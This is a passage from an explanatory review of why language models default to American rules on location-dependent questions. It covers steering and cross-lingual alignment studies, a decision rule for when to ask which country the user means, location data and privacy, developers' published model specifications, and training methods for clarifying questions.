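In the two-option questions, one answer was typically American, so a vector could succeed by steering the model away from the United States without steering it towards Turkey. The researchers therefore repeated the test with five options from different countries, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also tried a "universal" vector for each country, which was the average of the other countries' vectors.

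| Country | Language only | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 29% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 57% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 44% | 53% | 84% |
| United States | 22% | 37% | 60% | 85% |

The question stayed the same and only the activations changed, so this intervention shows that many of the model's mistakes were selection errors. The universal vector's success also suggests that part of the signal means something like "give the local answer", whichever country that is. But steering never worked as well as naming the country, and it barely helped in French. The researchers also picked the best layer and strength for each country, which probably inflates the results.

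The bottom row of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply default to the United States. When asked in English with no location given, Gemma chose the American option only 22% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that English is so international that it doesn't point clearly to one country, but they leave the question open.

Steering can also miss the intended country. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model's answer placed in the Levant. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. Tax deadlines depend on the country, so steering only to the right region isn't enough. Most of the questions concerned names, cities and customs, so the study is weaker evidence about law. It also doesn't show what in training made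 the model ignore the language of the question.

### Sharing knowledge across languages

Developers want a model that has learned a fact in English to give it in Korean too. This is useful for the percentage of water in the human body, which is the same everywhere, but harmful for the emergency number, which varies by country. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested whether methods that share knowledge between languages also spread answers that should stay local.

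The study applied four methods to a base version of Google's Gemma 3. The first trained it on 6,000 English requests and replies translated into Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The second added training that made the model's activations for a sentence and its translation more alike. The third trained it to prefer replies in the language of the question. The fourth used no training and added a steering vector that pointed towards English.

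All four methods raised average accuracy on questions with the same answer everywhere, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered it on questions about local life with the country removed. The method that trained the model to prefer the question's language lowered it most, by 3.4 points, although it did teach the model to reply in that language. All three trained models also chose American or British answers to non-English questions more often as training progressed.

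Because every version started from the same model, this is an intervention, and it shows one way American facts can reach other languages. But it doesn't fully isolate the cause. All three trained versions used translated English replies, and Han and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on replies written by local people, so the damage could come partly from the translated content and partly from making the languages more alike inside the model. The effects are also small, and the questions had fixed options.

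Steering recovered some of the loss. For the model trained only on translated replies, a vector like the one Veselovsky and colleagues used raised accuracy on local questions from 46.9% to 48.1%. Han and colleagues found that steering towards English worked best at layer 20 of 48 and steering towards local answers at layer 28. Using both improved accuracy on both kinds of question. The more strongly aligned models recovered less, so the researchers conclude that some local knowledge is lost for good. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since another method might still recover that knowledge.

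### Instruction tuning and human raters

Tuned models list more answers than base models, and Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that the United States becomes the extra example they usually add. The two trends are closely correlated in LocQA, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. Researchers could test this by tuning the same base model twice, once with example replies that list several countries and once without them.

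Human raters could strengthen the default by preferring answers that are correct where they live. In the public datasets that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, American forms made up 81% of the forms in preference and safety datasets, compared with 76% overall. These percentages measure only the kind of English in the datasets, so they don't show whether raters marked down correct British answers. None of these studies changed who did the rating.

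Tuning can change how a model treats countries. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and their tuned versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Six of the base models were close to neutral. In English, tuning moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China. Tuning made all three Western models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese ones more favourable, although a split this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. The base models may have had preferences that the test didn't reveal.

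Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates after pretraining. That conclusion doesn't transfer easily to tax or tenancy law, because taking a side in a dispute and assuming where a user lives seem to be separate behaviors. If tuning generally made models default to their developer's country, Chinese models should apply Chinese rules to questions in English. Wang and Suresh found that when these models choose a single country, they mostly apply American rules.

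Instruction tuning does not push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between a person's preferences and cultural norms. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards the person's preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms. Instruction tuning covers many different datasets and goals, so it probably has no single effect on defaults.

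### Pressure to give one answer

Wang and Suresh's prompt demanding a single answer tripled the share of English replies that relied on American rules alone. It made models rely on one country or bloc much more often, but the share of those English replies that used American rules barely changed, from 83% without the added prompt to 82% with it. The demand for a single answer therefore helps explain why replies leave out other countries, but the preference for American rules must come from somewhere else.

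### Hidden instructions and location data

A provider could create a default by adding a hidden instruction such as "assume the user is American", or reduce one by telling the model the user's location. Wang and Suresh ruled out such additions for three of their seven models by running open models on their own computers. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, relied on American rules alone in 49% of its English replies across all three conditions. The shares were similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they accessed through the companies' own services. A model can therefore default to American rules without hidden instructions, though such instructions may strengthen or weaken the default in a particular product.

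Location data probably explains some of the differences between chatbots. In Hart's informal test of crisis lines, ChatGPT and Gemini gave different countries' phone numbers when only the apparent location of the internet connection changed. This shows that a chatbot product can give local answers without any change to what its model learned in training.

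## When should a model ask which country, and when may it assume?

A model should ask which country a user means when a wrong guess is fairly likely and would do real harm. If a wrong guess would do little harm, it can answer and say which country the answer is for. If the country is almost certain, it can simply answer. For questions about public rules and services, Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot without the user's location either ask for it or state the scope of its answer, and never rely on the question's language alone. Their recommendation doesn't settle which of the two to do, but simple arithmetic can help.

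### A decision rule

The rule below is an untested illustration with invented numbers. It compares three of the possible responses by the average trouble they cause users. One unit of trouble is the nuisance of answering one question.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the guessed country is right | varies |
| $H$ | Harm to someone who takes a foreign rule for a local one | varies |
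| $n$ | Share of users who notice a stated scope | 0.7 |
| $s$ | Cost of stating the scope, mainly extra reading | 0.2 |
| $c$ | Cost of asking | 1 |

A silent default does harm only when the guess is wrong, so its average loss is $(1-p)H$. A stated scope does that harm only to people who fail to notice the scope, but everyone has to read it, so its average loss is $(1-p)(1-n)H + s$. Asking adds a loss of $c$ every time and, in this simple version, always leads to the right answer.

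Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord can keep a deposit. The model's best guess at the country is 60% likely to be right, and a wrong answer would be 20 times as bad as having to answer a clarifying question. In a second case, someone asks the date of Mother's Day, which is in March in Britain and May in the United States. The model's guess is again 60% likely to be right, but a mistake only means a late card. In a third case, the person asking about Mother's Day mentions posting the card by Royal Mail, so the country is almost certainly the United Kingdom.

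| Case | $p$ | $H$ | Silent default | Stated scope | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 2.6 | 1 | Ask |
| Mother's Day | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1 | State the scope |
| Mother's Day, with Royal Mail | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | about 0.2 | 1 | Just answer |

With $n$, $s$ and $c$ fixed, the choice depends only on the expected harm of a silent default, $L = (1-p)H$. Stating the scope is cheaper than saying nothing when it prevents more harm than it costs:

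$$nL > s, \quad \text{or} \quad L > \frac{s}{n} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

Asking is cheaper than stating the scope when

$$(1-n)L + s > c, \quad \text{or} \quad L > \frac{c-s}{1-n} = \frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx 2.67$$

So the model should just answer when $L$ is below about 0.29, answer and state the scope when $L$ is between about 0.29 and 2.67, and ask when it is higher. For the deposit question, the model should ask if it is less than 87% sure of the country, and leave out the scope only if it is more than 98% sure. A mistake about which wire in an old house is live can kill, so $H$ might be 10,000 or more for that question, and the model would need to be over 99.97% sure of the country to answer without asking.

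The middle option depends heavily on people noticing the scope. If only 20% did, the two thresholds would meet at 1 and stating the scope would never be the best choice. The 70% is a guess, and the true figure surely depends on where the scope appears. "In England and Wales, your landlord has 10 days" puts the scope next to the number. A warning at the end of a long reply that rules vary is much easier to miss.

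### What the rule leaves out

The formula leaves out the effort of a reader who notices the wrong country and must write again to get the date, and counting it changes the result for Mother's Day. If writing again takes as much effort as answering a question, this adds $(1-p)nc$, or 0.28, to the expected loss from stating the scope. The total becomes 0.60, so answering silently, at 0.40, is now the better choice. With $p$ at 0.6, stating the scope is best when $H$ is between 0.7 and 6.7 under the simple formula, but only when it is between 1.7 and 4.3 once the second message counts. In the deposit case, asking is still the best choice by a wide margin.

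A more serious omission is that asking helps only if the model knows the local rule. Suppose it gets the deposit rule wrong one time in five for tenants outside the guessed country, even after they say where they live. The cost of asking then rises from 1 to

$$1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 2.6$$

If a model states which country its answer covers, readers elsewhere who notice this still have to find the right rule on an official website. Asking which country the user means can also do harm when the model knows little about that country's law, because a user who has just named the country will expect the answer to fit it. It is better for the model to say that it isn't sure of the local rule and name the office that would know.

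The average also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread. If 99% of the people who ask a question live in one country and the model always answers for that country, the average harm is tiny, but 10,000 out of every million people get a foreign rule, and they come from the same few places every time. A New Zealander would get the wrong country's rule again and again, while an American would hardly ever get one. Anyone who thinks a service should work about equally well for all its users has a reason to want the model to state the scope, even where the calculation comes out against it. The 0.2 assumed here is also probably too high for three extra words.

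The burden of asking also varies. A person whose father has just collapsed shouldn't have to answer a question before getting an emergency number. A short comparison is better here than any of the rule's three responses: 911 in the United States and Canada, 999 or 112 in the United Kingdom, 112 in the rest of Europe. For the wiring question, the model can ask which country the person is in and, in the same reply, give advice that is right everywhere, such as switching off the power and testing the wire.

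Silent defaults are somewhat safer than the formula implies, because a wrong guess about the country does no harm if both countries have the same rule. But a model can apply the formula only if it recognises that the answer depends on location. If it doesn't, it will use a default silently, however high the stakes.

### Clues to the user's country

To estimate $p$, a model has to combine the clues in the conversation with what it knows about who usually asks such questions. Most clues are weaker than they look. Suppose that 60% of the people asking about deposits in English are American, and that 95% of the Americans write "neighbor", but so do 40% of the others, because of American spellcheckers or schoolbooks. When a question contains "neighbor", the chance that the writer is American is

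$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 0.78$$

That is higher than 60%, but the expected harm of a silent answer is still $0.22 \times 20 = 4.4$, so the model should ask.

| Clue | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Currency | Many countries have a dollar, and a buyer may quote the price of something sold abroad |
| Spelling | "Labour" is correct in Britain, Canada, Australia and India, and people outside the United States also write "labor" |
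| Name of an agency, form or law | Americans who live abroad still file returns with the IRS, so the name doesn't show which country's tenancy law applies |
| Earlier messages | They may concern a relative, a holiday or an old address |
| Account details, such as the billing country | People move, share accounts or use one that belongs to an employer |
| Network address | Roaming phones, company networks and VPNs (services that reroute a connection) can all show the wrong country |

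An agency's name is usually the strongest of these clues to the user's country, but only if the user brought it up. Suppose a Canadian asks about tax, gets a reply that mentions the IRS, and then asks, "So when do I send it to the IRS?" The second question looks like clear evidence that the user is American, but the model introduced the name. A model that ignores who mentioned the agency first would become more confident in its mistake.

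The relevant country depends on the question and may not be the one the user is in. If a woman from Leeds needs an ambulance while on holiday in Spain, the emergency number depends on where she is. Her income tax depends mainly on where she is resident. If she lets out a flat in Lyon, French law governs the tenant's deposit. Network location is therefore good evidence for emergency numbers and mains voltage, weaker evidence for tax, and sometimes no evidence for questions about property. For the deposit question, asking where the flat is would be more useful and less personal than asking where she is.

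Clues also differ in how precisely they identify a location. A pound sign doesn't distinguish Scotland from England, and an American billing address without a state isn't enough to determine how long a landlord has to return a deposit.

### Location data and privacy

A chatbot company normally receives a user's network address because it needs somewhere to send the reply, but many users won't expect the company to derive their location from that address and pass it to the model. Someone who asks a general question about the law may be uneasy when the answer names their city. A country's name reveals little on its own, but it can be sensitive next to a question about abortion, asylum or leaving a violent partner, especially if the company stores the conversation or another person can read it.

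The objection is strongest when location data is precise or its use is hidden. To choose a deposit rule, a model needs the user's country and sometimes the state or nation within it, but never the street. A company could also let users set their country, which would be more accurate than a guess from the network and easier to correct. But people who don't know that tenancy rules differ between countries have the least reason to look for this setting.

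OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, has covered this kind of information in more detail since the version of 29 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, a new section is about what a model knows from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tools. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit of using it against the risk that the information is out of date or that the model has misread it. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred.

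Several of these principles apply to the choice of country. A request made in one setting shouldn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so, so one question about a flat in Spain shouldn't make the model apply Spanish rules in every later answer. Nothing inferred from context may override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, so a user who asks about Canada should get Canadian rules whatever the stored profile contains. If someone asks how the model used such information, it should answer fully and correctly.

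The section also covers information appropriate in one context but not another. KIberblick gives the Spec's example of a woman who has told the model she is pregnant. The model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Revealing a country can be just as awkward. An employee who has asked about work permits in Canada wouldn't want Canadian spelling or holidays in an email to the boss in Manchester.

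Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the new guidance as telling the model to work context in silently or naturally where it can. That is sensible for someone's taste in writing, but if the model silently assumes a country, a reader whose VPN points to the Netherlands would get the Dutch deposit rule with no sign that it is Dutch. Naming the country solves most of this problem. If the answer begins "In the Netherlands, your landlord has…", the reader can spot the mistake, and the model needn't mention how it arrived at the country.

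### The case against asking every time

If 60% of users come from the country the model would guess, 60 out of every 100 clarifying questions ask people to confirm a correct assumption. People looking up a single date will find that tedious, and some will leave. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) argues generally that trivial questions waste the user's time and attention, and that an assumption the user can correct may serve better. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the model should normally attempt an answer and mention what further information would improve it. In a passage on AI agents that carry out tasks, the *Model Spec* also warns that constant requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically.

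Two of OpenAI's examples show when a model should assume and when it should ask. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model in the approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and offers to help if the user meant a different Rochester. In the rejected reply, it asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota. When a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model in the approved reply asks whether the user means the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Japan. OpenAI rejects a reply that gives San Francisco's roster without asking, unless the model's memory shows that the user supports that team.

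OpenAI counted the rejected reply about the Giants as a guess made without any context, even though the reply named San Francisco. By that standard, "In the United States, the tax year ends on 31 December" would be better than a bare date, but the model should also mention that other countries use other dates.

The rejected question in the Rochester example left out Rochester in Kent, England. A question meant to clarify the country can itself assume one. The most common example is "Which state do you live in?" It sounds careful and makes sense in the United States, Australia or India, but a tenant in Leeds can see from it that the model has already picked a country.

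The usual reply to the complaint about tedious questions is that the model can answer first, say which place the answer covers, and invite a correction. A model could tell the tenant: "In England and Wales it's 10 days from when you agree the amount. If the flat is somewhere else, tell me where." A reader in Leeds has the answer immediately, and a reader in Toronto knows that the 10-day figure doesn't apply. OpenAI similarly recommends that a model ask and get on with the work at the same time where feasible.

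Stating the assumed country at the top works less well for long answers. If the user wants a full tax calculation or a tenancy agreement, a wrong guess wastes everything after the first line, and a reader may copy out the useful part without the stated assumption. Asking first takes little time by comparison. Asking early also helps in a conversation that will probably continue, since the model can use the answer in many later replies.

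Sometimes nobody is there to answer a question, as when a company's software sends thousands of requests to a model and feeds the replies into another program. In another of the 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to translate some code and output only valid JavaScript. The rejected reply asks where the code will run. The approved one opens with a comment, which the computer ignores, saying that the code is for an environment called Node.js, so it discloses the model's assumption and keeps to the required format. A product with room for only one number could disclose the country it assumed by printing "10 days (England and Wales)".

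### What developers' published rules require

The 2025 *Model Spec* describes the choice in nearly the same terms as the decision rule. Under it, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. It should first check the conversation or trusted outside sources, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. That order works well for most missing facts, but a web search can't reveal where the user lives. In WildSEEK, searching was also associated with more silent American answers from two of the three chatbots.

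The document also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. A silent default gives one country's readers the best outcome and everyone else the worst. Asking which country the user means ranks in the middle, as no answer, at least until the user replies. An answer that names its country doesn't fit the list well, because "31 December in the United States" is true even for a reader in Leeds, who can't use it. OpenAI advises expressing uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and someone about to file a tax return would act differently on learning that the date was for the United States.

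The 2025 document ranked these instructions as "guidelines", its lowest level, which a developer or user can override even by implication. A company that tells the model to give one short answer may therefore unintentionally stop it from asking a clarifying question. Wang and Suresh found that requiring a single answer also removed nearly all comparisons between countries from replies in English.

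According to KIberblick, the current version says the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action would have serious consequences. That nearly prohibits silent defaults in all but trivial cases. Mowshowitz adds that if a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Covering every possibility is easy when a name has three meanings, but a question about tax could have almost 200 answers, one for each country, so the model still has to choose which to include.

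The Spec's examples don't settle the hard cases. One describes an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. Almost anyone would check then, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so the example gives little guidance on a question like the one about the tax year, where the model can make a decent guess and a wrong one would do moderate harm. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult.

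OpenAI's announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Anthropic relies on judgement even more. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's equivalent for Claude as a document about character and virtue. *Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and its content directly shapes Claude's training. Under this approach, whether Claude asks a tenant where the flat is depends less on a specific rule than on how well training has taught it to care about the tenant's situation.

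OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The published rules are therefore evidence of what the companies are aiming for, and finding out what the models do requires testing them.

### How often models ask in practice

OpenAI tests its models against the Spec, using GPT-5 Thinking as the judge, according to its alignment blog. The judge receives the Spec, the conversation and a rubric for the case, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It scores each reply five times, and OpenAI converts the median to a pass or a fail. Repeating the scoring removes some of the randomness, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time, such as treating American rules as the normal ones.

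In the audit by Wang and Suresh, about a quarter of the answers in English with no added prompt were general replies. Any reply that only asked about the country would be counted among these, so at most about a quarter of the answers did so. The true share is probably much lower, since a general explanation of how unemployment insurance works carries the same label. This limit doesn't cover replies that answered first and asked afterwards, which would appear under other labels.

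The most prominent test of this skill is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 doctors wrote the marking criteria. Two of its seven themes are relevant here. "Context seeking" covers conversations where the model lacks a fact it needs, and "global health" covers those where a good reply depends on local conditions, such as which diseases are common or which treatments are available. But a model could raise its score in both themes without asking where anyone lives, because the missing fact is often a symptom or a medicine rather than the country, and replies also earn marks for accuracy, completeness and clear writing.

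GPT-5.5 left out many necessary questions in the simulated client interviews of *DLawBench*. A one-line chatbot prompt gives a model much less reason to start an interview, so models could well ask a smaller share of the necessary questions in ordinary use.

It also matters whether a model asks before or after it answers. The chatbots that gave Hart an American crisis line and only then asked where he was would still get credit if we counted clarifying questions. Answering first would be fine for a question about a late birthday card, but someone in a crisis may dial the first number on the screen.

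## Which fixes change the default?

Telling a model where the user lives prevents many errors in which it picks the wrong country's rule, and giving it the text of the local rule fills many gaps in its knowledge. Researchers have tested both fixes on location-dependent questions, and a company can apply them without retraining the model. Training can also teach a model to ask better questions, but the methods with published results used trivia and writing tasks, so they may not make a model ask a tenant where the flat is.

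The table starts with fixes that act when someone uses the model and ends with those that act during training.

| Fix | What it mainly treats | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the user's location | Selection errors | Tested on place-dependent questions, mostly with the place in the question |
| Tell the model to state its scope | Makes a wrong choice visible | A recommendation that still needs testing |
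| Limit retrieval to one jurisdiction | Knowledge gaps | Working systems for legal and official texts |
| Attach the governing text | Knowledge gaps | Tested on medical guidelines |
| Train the model to ask | Selection errors | Tested on other kinds of ambiguity |
| Label pretraining text by place | Selection errors | Tested on place-dependent questions, with small models |
| Train on regional text | Knowledge gaps | Tested on news and on legal questions, with small models |
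| Use raters from several countries | Selection errors | Indirect, from the make-up of existing datasets |

### Giving the model the user's location

A company can put the user's location in the system prompt. A careful version might read: "The user's network address suggests England, but this may be wrong. When an answer depends on the place, say which place it covers. If the question concerns somewhere else, use that place's rules." The second sentence lets the user catch a wrong guess. The third covers cases such as a woman from Leeds who lets out a flat in Lyon and needs the French rules.

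Telling the model where the user is should work because models have often learned the local facts and lack only the location. In Arif and colleagues' study of customs, naming the country removed most of the advantage that English-speaking countries had. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, naming the country worked better than steering the model's activations. Both studies put the country in the question, though, and a model may fail to use a location that appears only in a system prompt. In Hart's test of crisis lines, Claude could report his location but still gave him an American number first.

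Telling a model the location doesn't give it local rules it never learned. Gemini models that were given the patient's region still did worse on international guidelines than on American ones.

### How assistants obtain a location

The companies explain on their help pages where they get a user's location: OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and a page by DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai service connects users to other companies' models.

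| Assistant | Source of the location | Precision | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Network address, saved memories, or the device if the user allows it | Country, state or city from the address, more from the device | Device sharing is off by default |
| Claude | Network address | City or region | Users can turn off its use in features such as web search |
| Gemini | Device, network address, or home and work addresses in the Google account | General area | Device permissions |
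| Duck.ai | Network address | Nearest city | Off by default |

ChatGPT can use a user's location to rewrite a search. OpenAI says that if someone in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, it may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". The same step could turn a question about the tax year from someone in Britain into a search for the British tax year. But the companies' examples are mostly about restaurants, news and weather, and they don't show that a model uses the location when it answers a legal question without searching.

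A company can also know the country without giving it to the model. Anthropic infers each user's country or region to enforce its terms and prevent abuse, and users can't switch that off. They can change the setting that covers features such as web search.

### A missing location that became the United States

Sometimes the American assumption comes from the software around the model. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes asking GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" through the API. The model replied that it didn't know. When the developer made web search available, the model answered that the user was probably in the United States, though it hadn't searched for anything.

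The developer had left the search tool's location blank, but the record returned with the reply listed it as the United States. When the developer asked where that location came from, the model quoted a line from its instructions: "The user is in an estimated location of United States."

Another participant replied that this was expected and that developers should set the location themselves. The first developer objected that this didn't help someone who didn't know where the users were, but found that setting the location type to "approximate" without naming a country stopped the service from filling in the United States.

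This is one developer's report, but it includes code to reproduce the problem and is direct evidence that a hidden instruction can create an American default. Retraining the model would be the wrong remedy here, because the model was using the location it was given.

The same mechanism might partly explain why web search made GPT-5.4 more likely to assume the United States in WildSEEK, but only if GPT-5.4 received the same line, which nobody has shown. The mechanism couldn't explain why Claude's rate also rose.

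Services handle a blank location differently. Another OpenAI interface, for building agents, sends no location to the search tool if the developer leaves the field out. Anthropic lets developers pass an approximate city, region, country and time zone to its search tool. A developer can easily check any of these services by asking the model which country the user is in.

### Telling the model to state its scope

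An instruction such as "name the jurisdiction before you give the rule" doesn't change which country the model picks, but it lets a reader in Toronto see that an answer is American. Wang and Suresh recommend stating the assumed scope at the start of the reply. If the model has to answer before it knows the place, they suggest briefly comparing several countries. They warn that long comparisons are hard to read, and that repeated questions can burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

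They say that these measures still need testing, on users as well as on models. In their experiment, a system prompt sentence requiring a single answer almost eliminated comparisons with other countries from the English replies, so a different sentence may be able to bring them back.

### Limiting retrieval to the right place

Retrieval fills a knowledge gap only if it fetches the law for the right jurisdiction. Ordinary search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so it can rank two cities' notices on the same subject equally high.

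*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a system that labels each document with its jurisdiction, issuer, dates and subject when it enters the collection. A model extracts the labels and people review them. The system uses them to filter the documents, and answers only if those left fit the question's place and date. If the labels only adjusted the ranking, a foreign rule that closely matched the question's wording could still come first.

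Dates matter too. One test question was about a city guideline that expired in May 2025, after which a separate document applied. Each of the 200 questions in the evaluation had a known source document, so the evaluation couldn't measure how well the system declines to answer when the right law is missing.

A filter also needs a jurisdiction to filter by. The system in *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) searches each question for 68 names in its collection, and uses a small language model to recognise forms such as "Chinese regulations". If the question names one jurisdiction, the system keeps only that jurisdiction's documents, but it removes the filter if the question asks for a comparison. The person in Leeds who asks when the tax year ends names no jurisdiction, so the country has to come from location data or a clarifying question.

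Developers can build a rougher filter by restricting web search to chosen sites, of which OpenAI allows up to 100. A British advice service could allow only gov.uk, which would exclude the IRS website. But gov.uk covers both English and Scottish law, so a tenant in Glasgow could still get the English deposit rule.

A model given the right documents can still confuse where they come from. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, 4% of errors were answers that cited a document but mistook its jurisdiction. Another 8% attributed a fact to the wrong document or the wrong level of law.

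An operator that already knows which text applies, such as a city housing office, can attach it instead of relying on search. Attaching the text worked best in the neuroradiology study.

### Training a model to ask

When people compare replies to train an assistant, a rater who sees a clarifying question beside a complete answer may well prefer the answer, even if it rests on an assumption, because the rater never sees where the question would have led. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed judging a clarifying question by the answers that follow it. Their method works like this:

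1. Take a question with several acceptable answers, and treat each answer as the one that a different user wants.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a simulated user reply to each clarifying question in line with the answer that user wants.
4. Have a model answer again, now with the user's reply.
5. Score each first response by the share of users who end up with the right answer.

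With $k$ users, the score of a first response $r$ is

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $y_i$ is the answer user $i$ wants and $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer that user gets. The method wasn't designed for jurisdictions, but it is easy to apply to the deposit question. Suppose the three users are tenants in Leeds, Los Angeles and Lyon, and the model assumes California unless it learns otherwise.

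| First response | Leeds | Los Angeles | Lyon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21 days." | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "How large was the deposit?" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "Where is the flat?" | Right | Right | Right | 1 |

The scores produce pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

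$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_p \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_p \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_r \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_r \mid h)}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the prompt, $r_p$ is the preferred response and $r_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to changes from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

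### Results on trivia questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method on 1,960 short factual questions from Google searches. The table gives an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of acceptable answers it found.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
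| Always asks, trained on ordinary preference scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the answers that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the answers that follow | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging clarifying questions by their results beat ordinary preference scores by 4 to 6 points in all three models. But part of the gain from asking may come from the simulated user. Asking raised scores even on questions with only one acceptable answer, where there should be nothing to clarify. Unlike a real tenant who doesn't know the deposit rule, the simulated user knew the right answer when replying and may have hinted at it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but less direct hints may have remained.

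The system that chose whether to ask is closer to what a chatbot needs, but it was poor at telling which questions were ambiguous. The Llama 2 version matched human labels 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. A separate model trained only to make this decision reached 59.0%. The system was better at recognising when its direct answer would be right (61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices).

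### Two changes the method would need

When asking a question and answering directly score the same, the method favours the direct answer, which discourages pointless questions. But if a model knows only the Californian deposit rule, asking where the flat is doesn't improve its answer. Asking then scores 1/3, the same as answering "21 days", and the tie-break rewards the model for giving the American answer without saying that it is American. Training would therefore reinforce the default where the model knows least. One remedy is to score an honest "I'm not sure of the French rule" above a wrong answer.

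Apart from ties, asking carries no penalty. If 99 of 100 simulated tenants lived in California, answering "21 days" would score 0.99 and asking "Where is the flat?" would score 1, so the model would learn to ask all 100. Subtracting a small penalty, such as 0.05, for every clarifying question would make answering score higher in this case, while a question that helps two tenants out of three would still score much higher than guessing. The penalty should be larger when the user wants the date of Mother's Day than when they want a legal deadline, because a wrong guess does less harm.

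### Training on longer conversations

*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, it simulates how the conversation might continue, estimates how much the reply contributes to the final result, and uses that estimate as a reward in training. Asking which country's rules apply before a long tax calculation could earn a high reward, because the user wouldn't need the whole calculation redone.

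On three tasks, including collaborative document writing, the method performed 18.5% better on average than the baselines, and model judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. These results show that the method can help real users, but the tasks didn't test whether a model asks where someone lives.

Recent models could still benefit from such training. In the *DLawBench* interviews by Zhang and colleagues, the top nine models scored between 39% and 64% on inquiry in Chinese cases.

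### Labelling the pretraining text

Mukherjee and colleagues added place labels to news articles as short headers. A developer can later put a header in the same format before a question, naming the user's country. The model should then be more likely to use facts it was trained on under that country's label.

Most of the benefit came from the label in the prompt. The test included each question for two countries, and without a label the two prompts are identical, so a model can't get both right. With a label, the larger model trained without labels got both right in about a fifth of the pairs, and training with labels added less than 3 percentage points. Even in the best case, the model got at least one answer wrong in three quarters of the pairs, although these models are tiny by current standards.

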